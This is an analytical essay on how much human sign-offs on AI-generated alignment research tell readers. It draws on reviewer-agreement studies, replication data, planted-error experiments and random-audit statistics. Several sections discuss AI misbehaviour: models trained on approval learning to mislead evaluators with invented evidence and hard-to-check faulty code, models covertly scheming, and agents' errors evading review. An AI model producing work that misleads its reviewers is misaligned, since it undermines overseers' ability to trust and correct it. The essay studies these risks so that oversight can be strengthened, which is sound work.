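# Procedures that make human endorsements of AI research informative

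## What an endorsement tells a reader who cannot check the work

In research, an endorsement is a named person's public statement that a piece of work is sound enough to rely on. The endorser answers for that statement. An author endorses a paper by signing it, a safety researcher endorses an assessment of a new AI model by signing off on it, and an outside mathematician endorses a company's proof by telling a journalist that it is correct. Anonymous referees make much the same judgments without giving their names.

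People rely on endorsements because they cannot repeat most research or even follow it. In *Experts*, an essay on how laypeople can choose whom to trust, Goldman (2001) separates two kinds of statement in an expert's argument. A novice may be able to check exoteric statements, which lie outside the specialty, but cannot tell whether esoteric statements, which belong to it, are true. Because esoteric statements make up much of a typical argument, the novice usually has to rely on indirect reasons for thinking that the expert has good grounds for the conclusion, rather than on those grounds themselves.

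AI-generated research puts experts in a position similar to a novice's. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents a topic and a standing instruction to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They point out that every publication system assumes the author has checked the work before referees check it again. When one person can generate more than they can read, that first check doesn't happen. They mention ScientistTwo, an automated research system whose builders generated 86 papers and had human reviewers read 33.

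A bad endorsement could do the most harm in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI agents already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this could develop. In the early stages, agents run experiments, while people set the targets and assemble the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Later, the agents propose the lines of research and increasingly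 write the assessments too, and people evaluate them much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. Whoever decides whether to deploy the next model then has more papers than they can read, and must rely on the assessment's conclusion and the word of the people who approved the work.

### Correctness and persuasiveness

A work is correct if its claims are true and follow from the evidence given. Its persuasiveness is how likely its presentation is to win approval, with correctness held fixed. The two are loosely connected. They often go together because careful people tend to write carefully, so a reader who judges by style can do reasonably well for a long time. But Goldman warns that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are, and cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever there is a lucrative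 market for it. Language models have made polish almost effortless, so it is now even weaker evidence of the care behind a paper.

A simple experiment can separate the effect of presentation on endorsements from the effect of the research itself. Researchers prepare two versions of one paper with the same claims, data and analysis. One version has tidy figures and a fluent account of earlier work, and the other is plain. Each endorser is randomly assigned to read one version. If the endorsement rates differ by more than chance would explain, presentation caused the difference.

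The test requires a fairly strict definition of presentation. Suppose a paper's data show that a training method halves a model's rate of deception, but the abstract says the method prevents deception. The abstract's claim is false, so the fault is one of correctness rather than presentation.

An endorser who signs everything would pass this test, because they would give both versions the same verdict, but their endorsement would be useless. A second test can detect this by keeping the presentation fixed, planting an error in one version, and checking whether the endorsement changes. The reader mostly wants to know the result of this second test, which has a standard measure.

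### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an endorsed paper is correct:

P(correct | endorsed) = P(endorsed | correct) × P(correct) / P(endorsed)

The same formula holds with "incorrect" in place of "correct". Dividing the one equation by the other removes P(endorsed) and leaves a rule about odds:

odds of correctness after the endorsement = likelihood ratio × odds before it

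The likelihood ratio is P(endorsed | correct) divided by P(endorsed | incorrect), or how many times as often correct work is endorsed as incorrect work. The denominator is the false endorsement rate, the share of incorrect work that the endorser approves. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the endorsement carries no information because it doesn't change the odds that the work is correct.

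In an invented example, 60 of 100 papers are correct, and the endorser approves 85% of the correct papers and 65% of the incorrect ones.

| | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is 85/65, or about 1.3. Of the 77 endorsed papers, 51 are correct, which is 66%. Without the endorsement, a reader could already have put the chance that a paper is correct at 60%, so the endorsement adds six percentage points. The endorser approves most of the correct papers and rejects about a third of the incorrect ones, and is neither lazy nor dishonest. These rates are not obviously unfair to real referees, who miss most of the errors that experimenters plant, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira's reading of the evidence.

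A refusal from the same person would be more informative than an endorsement. Only 9 of the 23 papers without an endorsement are correct, so a refusal lowers the probability that a paper is correct from 60% to 39%. However, readers seldom hear about refusals.

Rejecting more of the incorrect papers would make an endorsement much more informative than approving more of the correct ones would. If the endorser approved all 60 correct papers but still passed 65% of the incorrect ones, the ratio would rise to 1.54 and the chance that an endorsed paper is correct to 70%, the highest values possible at that false endorsement rate. If the endorser still approved 85% of the correct papers but passed only 20% of the incorrect ones, the ratio would be 4.25 and the chance 86%.

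How much an endorsement tells a reader also depends on the share of papers that are correct to begin with. If only 20 of 100 papers are correct, the original endorser's approval raises the chance that a paper is correct from 20% to about 25%. This matters when AI agents write the papers and nobody has measured what share are correct.

A low ratio misleads only readers who misjudge it. A reader who knows that the ratio is 1.3 will shift their opinion a little and still treat the paper as doubtful, although this means that a great deal of research yields very little usable knowledge. A reader who thinks the same endorser's ratio is 10 will believe an endorsed paper with 94% confidence, when the right figure is 66%.

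### Why AI-generated research may lower the ratio

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-generated alignment research will be harder to catch than errors in human work, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, where reasonable experts differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge (most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus). The argument is about the fuzzy tasks that humans systematically misjudge.

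The best-developed argument concerns optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so agents learn to produce work that looks right to human judges. This training removes the errors that judges notice but not the ones they miss.

Suppose the agents revise every paper the endorser rejected among the 100 and, to be generous, that they repair all 14 incorrect ones. Then 74 papers are correct, and the endorser approves all of those along with the 26 incorrect papers that got through the first time. The research has improved, but the false endorsement rate is 100% and the likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader should have 74% confidence in each paper whether or not it carries an endorsement. If the agents had polished the rejected papers without repairing any, the ratio would also be 1, but only 60 papers would be correct, and the endorser could not tell the two outcomes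 apart.

AI errors may also differ from the human errors that referees have learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it, even though it is trivial to fix once noticed.

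Humans may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. A solution for systems much more capable than people might rest on concepts no human has, or on patterns an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. An endorser could then judge the argument only by how it looks. This is the most speculative part of the case, since it concerns research that does not exist yet.

Correlated errors are harmful even when every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming. The papers make a strong case if treated as independent, but they all fail if they rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers also share biases.

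The same problem limits what extra endorsers can contribute. Ten endorsers with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would together raise a reader's confidence from 60% to about 95% if they made their mistakes independently. If they all miss the same things, the other nine endorsements add nothing to the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so an outsider gains no new evidence by counting them. Simply adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth about two independent votes.

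Other sciences can tolerate undetected errors because later work tends to expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon it, and the mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot rely on such slow correction, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

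Their paper does not try to measure the size of the effect. It relies on reasoning about training and on how models behave in other settings, such as when they produce compelling but false mathematical proofs. It does not establish how often a competent reviewer misses agents' errors in alignment work. The direction of the effect seems right to the extent that developers do train on approval, but the effect could be anywhere from a nuisance to large enough to bring the ratio to 1.

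### Judging the output and judging the process

An endorser can rely on more than the paper itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it. Someone evaluating a string theory textbook could focus on the output by reading it and trying to follow the claims, or on the process by asking about the authors' reputations and the peer review.

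Most real judgements mix the two, often without anyone noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears a suspect, Bob, give a long, consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because of the detail, and partly because Bob does not seem capable of inventing so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove very little. Similarly, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the employee is honest.

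Endorsers who did well with human papers may do worse with AI ones, even if they read just as carefully. They had a good deal of background evidence that their colleagues were trying to get things right, but they may have little such evidence about an agent, so their endorsement has to depend more on the reading itself. A reader who cannot check the paper learns from a signature only about the process the paper went through, and nothing more about its contents, so the endorsement is only as good as that process.

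Carlsmith still thinks the evaluation problem is partly tractable. The near-term target is research at the level of the best human experts, and experts already evaluate each other's work at that level. Much alignment research is also what Carlsmith calls normal science, in which experiments constrain ideas and formal methods can check some of the steps. It has advantages over biology or physics, since researchers can inspect the inside of a model and rerun experiments at computer speed. Companies that want to automate other kinds of research face similar evaluation problems, so money will go into solving them.

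Automated empirical research could also help bootstrap evaluation by testing the evaluation methods themselves. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties, with the model's help, arrive at the same results. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see which forms of AI assistance let those people catch the mistakes.

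Carlsmith is less optimistic about conceptual research, where no experiment or formal check arrives in time and people can only think and argue. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples, and both have a poor record of settling disputes. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects conceptual alignment work to be harder to automate than experiments for the same reason, that it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. The safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to decide what many experiments imply about a model that nobody has deployed yet. Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on this, but they disagree about how much depends on such judgements early on. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the current kind of experiment can get the field to AI researchers as good as the best human ones, while Bowkis and colleagues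 find judgement calls even in tasks that look well defined, such as choosing which behaviours an automated test should look for.

Clymer (2025) gives a more hopeful answer, based almost entirely on process, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. Clymer argues that people need not recognise correct conclusions as long as they can recognise when an agent is improving its beliefs well, by updating on evidence and flagging what it does not know. Clymer proposes training agents to do this on questions where graders have no strong opinions, since the habit might then carry over to questions that nobody can grade. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with. One commenter objected that the "slop" critics fear is subtly rather than plainly bad and hard to tell from good work, and such work could imitate good epistemic habits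 too.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Some research needs very little vouching. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is too long for a referee to check by reading. Within two days, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof. Such checks test only whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but on that question their false endorsement rate is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio is very high.

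People still have to vouch that the formal statement means what it should. Maintainers and users of Lean certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), and the first of their four criteria was that the statement was correct. This case was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

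A proof can be checked in Lean without proving the advertised theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. People usually discover an error like that because nobody can prove a false statement. The error is harder to notice when the Lean statement is true but weaker than the advertised one, because it can still be proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who relied only on "checked in Lean" would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of those theorems.

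Sometimes a casual reading is not enough to check even the statement of a theorem. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions behind its statement run to about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the theorem's exceptional cases.

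Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Friedman also points out that the OpenAI papers list their author only as "OpenAI", so no named person answers for them.

Benchmarks similarly leave part of the work to human judgement. Chen and colleagues note that their experiments use an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, to test whether a fix works. The benchmark determines the score, but people must still judge whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. Cotton-Barratt classes the design of such measures with conceptual research for purposes of automation. In alignment research, whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure can be most of what the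 reader needs to know.

Four procedures might lower the false endorsement rate for work that no machine can settle, or at least tell readers how high it is. In a random audit, someone closely checks claims or papers that are randomly chosen after the endorser has signed, so the endorser cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. Blinded review hides from the reviewer whether a human or an AI produced the work, since knowing this can sway a verdict without bearing on correctness. Endorsers can stake their reputation on forecasts by giving probabilities for later events, such as a successful replication, and making their track record public. Assigned critics look for errors rather than try to reach a balanced verdict, and an adjudicator rules on whether their objections are valid.

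## How well reviewers judge research without these procedures

Each of the four procedures has to improve on how well reviewers judge work when they only read it and give a verdict. Measuring that baseline directly would mean giving reviewers papers already known to be correct or incorrect, without telling them which are which, and counting the incorrect papers they approve. Nobody appears to have done this for alignment research. The existing measurements are partial, many come from other fields, and none gives the likelihood ratio on its own.

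### How often reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers is easy to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. When two reviewers give opposite answers to a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40% of such questions, their error rates must average at least 20%.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agreed about research proposals, because they needed human judgements to test whether AI models can judge such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, each answering one of 45 motivating questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They were drawn from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience.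 They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether a preference was more than one person's opinion, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion.

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
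| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart, same question | 83% |
| The same, but proposals from different questions | 79% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%, so the researchers' first impressions were almost no help in predicting which proposals their colleagues would prefer. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose clearly only among researchers who were strongly confident after discussing, and rose again when only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart were counted. The last step was to cap how often a proposal could appear, because one appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs.

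The 77% is also an estimate, because for many of the 92 pairs no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals. In those cases, the comparison uses one person's score for the first proposal and another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The 77% therefore describes comparisons that somebody had already found easy. An endorser has to judge whatever paper arrives, and for unselected proposals the figure is nearer 53%. However, an endorser can decline to sign when unsure, which would similarly filter out low-confidence judgments. The researchers also spent only about six minutes alone on each proposal and four more in discussion, and might have agreed more if given a day.

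TASTE's labels record which proposal an expert preferred. Nobody carried out the projects, so there is no way to tell whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. The discussion transcripts suggest that more careful reading would settle only some of the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Results might eventually show whose expectations were right, but differences in weighting are not really about correctness.

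Reviewers of finished papers agree more than this, though by less than one might hope. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's chairs, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

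*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee would again have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so growth had not made the process noticeably noisier. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so even when one committee is unanimous, another may disagree.

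Some of this disagreement is harmless. Many papers were borderline, and if near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. The committees were also judging novelty and interest, not just soundness. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

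### Agreement without correctness

High agreement between reviewers would not show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references. The committees would make the same decisions, but those decisions would be worthless.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 500 research decisions to make, such as which line of work on AI agents would gain momentum. The systems could use only papers from before a cutoff date, and later papers supplied the answers. Three annotators, who all had doctorates or were working towards them, rated 1,200 of the responses from 1 to 7 on how willing they would be, as sceptical reviewers, to adopt the decision. They did not know what had happened later, and were told not to give credit for length, polish, confidence or technical vocabulary alone.

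The annotators agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) and 98.5% of paired ratings within a point of each other. To cover all 10,000 responses, Tian and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings and used its predictions as the persuasiveness score. That score correlated only 0.09 with how well the decision matched later developments, and 0.19 with how well its individual claims held up. When responses from each of the four underlying language models were analyzed separately, the correlation with later developments was slightly negative.

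The fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings that were not used to fit it. If its errors are unrelated to the outcomes, correcting for them would raise the 0.09 correlation only to about 0.12. The outcome measure is a more serious worry. In two of the four kinds of task, it measures how similar the response's wording is to descriptions of later work, and every system averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, which leaves little variation for persuasiveness to predict. A sensible forecast can also fail through bad luck, and a field can pursue a poor direction. Judging whether a finished experiment supports its conclusion ought to be easier than judging a forecast, so ForeSci is better evidence about endorsements of a research strategy than about endorsements of a result.

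Citations are a cruder measure of finished papers, but they show a similar pattern. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among 414 accepted papers. They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and among these, papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. But the pattern fits the earlier invented example, in which a refusal was more informative than an approval.

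### How often published findings replicate

Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is probably the most familiar endorsement in science, though the referees are usually anonymous. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested how reliable that endorsement is in the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's teams sampled claims from 3,900 papers and tried several ways of assessing them.

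In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) used new data to try to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, had other researchers review each plan in advance, and chose samples large enough that the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Of the papers, 49% replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

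This does not mean that half of the papers were wrong. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, particularly if the effect is smaller than the original paper reported. The new study may also differ from the old one in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator could keep Obama, which preserves the materials, or substitute the current president, which may preserve the point of the experiment, and the two choices could give different answers. Replicators may also make mistakes. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, because both studies can use the same faulty measure and misread the data in the same way. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

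SCORE sampled only published papers, so its estimate that 49% of them replicate isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. The ratio also depends on how often the papers that journals rejected would have replicated. If 40% of all submitted papers would have replicated, publication had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for replication. If 25% would have, the ratio was about 2.9, and if 49% would have, it was 1, meaning that publication was no evidence that a paper would replicate. Nobody has replicated a matching sample of rejected manuscripts, so the actual ratio is unknown.

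Some evidence suggests that reviewers could have filtered out more than they did. The Center for Open Science reports that people who forecast the replication results were right roughly three-quarters of the time, so there were often warning signs. No single sign is likely to be enough, however, because the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### Errors that reviewers miss

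Planting errors in a manuscript makes it possible to test reviewers against known flaws. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the British Medical Journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Those who had to sign their reports found no more than those who stayed anonymous. This suggests that putting a name to a judgement, such as an endorsement, does not by itself make anyone read more carefully.

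In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger version with 607 reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and short training courses made little difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection had found more errors than those who did not. Researchers have since used the same design to test AI reviewers.

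These counts may understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who has found two good reasons to reject a paper has little motive to list the other seven errors. Papers with nine major errors are also unusual, and medical reviewers of that period may differ from the people who now vouch for alignment research.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers at NeurIPS about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. One explanation was that one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had wanted to accept, because it judged that they had a fatal flaw. That number is small, but it includes only flaws that somebody found. The committees agreed to accept 99 other papers, and the experiment did not measure how many of those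 contained an error that everyone missed.

### Work that training has fitted to its judges

All of these reviewers judged work that no one had optimised to win their approval, except in the ordinary sense that authors want to be published. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that scores well on an automatic imitation of human judgement.

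Evaluators judged a model's output on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

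The measurements include the false endorsement rate, and the likelihood ratio can be no higher than 1 divided by that rate.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Highest possible ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of the same task | 41% → 65% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
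| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluator wrote. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

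Whether ordinary training has this effect is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. In the full version of their critique, they call this evidence partial but think the bugs alone cast doubt on the conclusions.

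The critique casts more doubt on the claim about how models become misleading than on the measurements of the evaluators. The figures from before training came from models that had only learned to imitate existing answers, and people under time pressure still approved between 30% and 47% of those models' wrong answers. The figures from after training show how badly evaluators can do against output that exploits their habits, even if the bugs made those habits unrealistically easy to exploit. But the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in a realistic training run, so it does not reliably measure the optimisation pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

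### The likelihood ratio of an unaided endorsement

A detection rate can be turned into a likelihood ratio with one simplifying assumption. Say that an incorrect paper contains one false load-bearing claim, meaning a claim whose falsity would overturn the main conclusion. A reviewer notices the error with probability *d* and then refuses to endorse. Otherwise the reviewer treats the paper exactly like a correct one. The false endorsement rate is then (1 − *d*) times the rate for correct papers, which gives

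likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − *d*)

Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found roughly 30% of the major errors, and *d* = 0.3 gives a ratio of about 1.4. If three such reviewers missed errors independently and any one of them could block the endorsement, the ratio would be 2.9. It would be lower if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

A comparable ratio from NeurIPS measures how well one committee's decisions predict another's. In 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers the other accepted and 15% of those the other rejected, a ratio of 3.3. This ratio could overstate how well acceptance indicates correctness, because the committees may share blind spots, or understate it, because much of their disagreement was about interest and novelty.

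A reasonable guess for the ratio of a careful but unaided endorsement of an ordinary empirical paper is therefore between 1.4 and 3. A reader who began at 60% confidence would end between about 68% and 82%. For research proposals and strategic judgements, the TASTE and ForeSci results suggest a ratio closer to 1. None of these studies measured expert reviewers of finished, AI-generated alignment papers. The ratio for those could well be lower, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give. Under the same assumption, an endorsement with a ratio of 10 would require the endorser to catch nine out of ten errors that undermine a paper's conclusions, about three times the rate at which the medical reviewers caught planted errors.

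## Random audits: how many claims to check

Studies of reviewers in general leave much uncertainty about how much one person's endorsement is worth. A random audit can reduce that uncertainty for a particular endorser, because an auditor checks a random sample of the claims that person has already endorsed and counts the errors. Expecting an audit may also make the endorser read more carefully, but that effect depends on different quantities than the error estimate does, and the evidence for it comes from other sources.

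### From the list of claims to the published result

A random audit starts with a numbered list of the claims in a paper, or of the papers an endorser has approved. Making such a list is practical. To test auditors, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, extracted 50 claims from the output of each of three AI research systems. But a random draw can't select a claim that isn't on the list. For example, a paper that tests a model for deception relies on the claim that its benchmark measures deception. Authors often leave such claims unstated, so someone other than the authors should check the list for missing claims.

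Next the endorser signs, and deposits the list, the paper and its artifacts (the code, data, logs and experiment records) where nobody can alter them. Nobody draws the sample until this is done. If the endorser knew in advance which ten of 200 claims the auditor would check, they could read only those ten closely, and a clean result would be no evidence about the other 190. They could also delete a doubtful claim if they could still edit the list after the draw.

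Inspectors of accounting firms follow the same order. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US listed companies, and those firms' signed opinions are a kind of endorsement. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors choose which completed audits to review, and the firm cannot influence the choice.

Neither the endorser, the auditor nor the developer of the AI should control the random draw of claims to check, since anyone who picks the numbers in private can redraw until the sample suits them. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes election officials' simple solution. At a public meeting, they roll 20 ten-sided dice and use the digits as the starting number for an open-source program that selects the ballots to recheck. Anyone with the list of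 ballots and the starting number can repeat the selection.

The auditor then checks each selected claim against the artifacts and publishes how many claims were on the list, how many were drawn and how many proved false. The count should include unfinished checks, or an endorser could escape a bad result by failing to produce the records. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) take this precaution in a protocol for testing discoveries by AI agents. Every audit that starts uses up part of an error allowance set in advance, even if the audit is never finished.

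### The chance of finding at least one error

Let *p* be the share of claims on the list that are false, and *s* the auditor's sensitivity, the chance that an auditor who examines a false claim recognises it as false. One random check exposes an error with probability *ps*, and fails to with probability 1 − *ps*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, so

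P(at least one error found) = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) calculated how many audits this requires. They propose that auditors question the people responsible for a laboratory's AI-generated work to find out whether they understand it. Their failure rate is the share of audits that would end in a failure, so it corresponds to *ps*, or to *p* if the auditors miss nothing.

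| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. If 10% of the claims are false, 22 random checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim, whether the list contains 200 claims or 20,000. This is the main reason to use random audits when AI agents write more than anyone can read.

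Sensitivity matters as much as the error rate, because only their product enters the formula. If 10% of claims are false and the auditor recognises only half of the false ones, *ps* is 5%, and the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of catching at least one rises from 22 to 45. If the auditor recognises 30%, roughly the rate at which medical reviewers caught planted errors, the number rises to 76.

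The share of errors an auditor catches depends heavily on the available records and tools. Queen and colleagues planted errors in an AI-written paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others, who also had the research records and an AI agent to help search them, found an average of 3.5 each. That is fourteen times as many, though the groups were very small.

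The formula also assumes that the auditor never rejects a true claim. An auditor who wrongly rejects one true claim in 20 has a 68% chance of rejecting at least one when checking 22 true claims. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, 19 of the 33 findings from the better-equipped reviewers matched no planted error, though some may have been real, unplanted errors. Someone therefore has to confirm an alleged error before it counts against the endorser.

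### What a clean sample leaves possible

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no false claims. For a perfect auditor, the limit after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 30 clean checks, up to 10% of the claims could still be false (the exact figure is 9.5%). If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean.

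Ning and colleagues calculate the exact upper limit on an event's rate as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials, none of which produced the event, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. They ran 96 such trials, so with α at 1%, the rate could still be as high as 4.7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 459 trials without the event.

If the auditor catches only a fraction *s* of errors, the limit applies to *ps*, so the limit on the error rate *p* is larger by a factor of 1/*s*. After thirty clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 20% if the auditor's sensitivity is 50%, or about a third if it is 30%.

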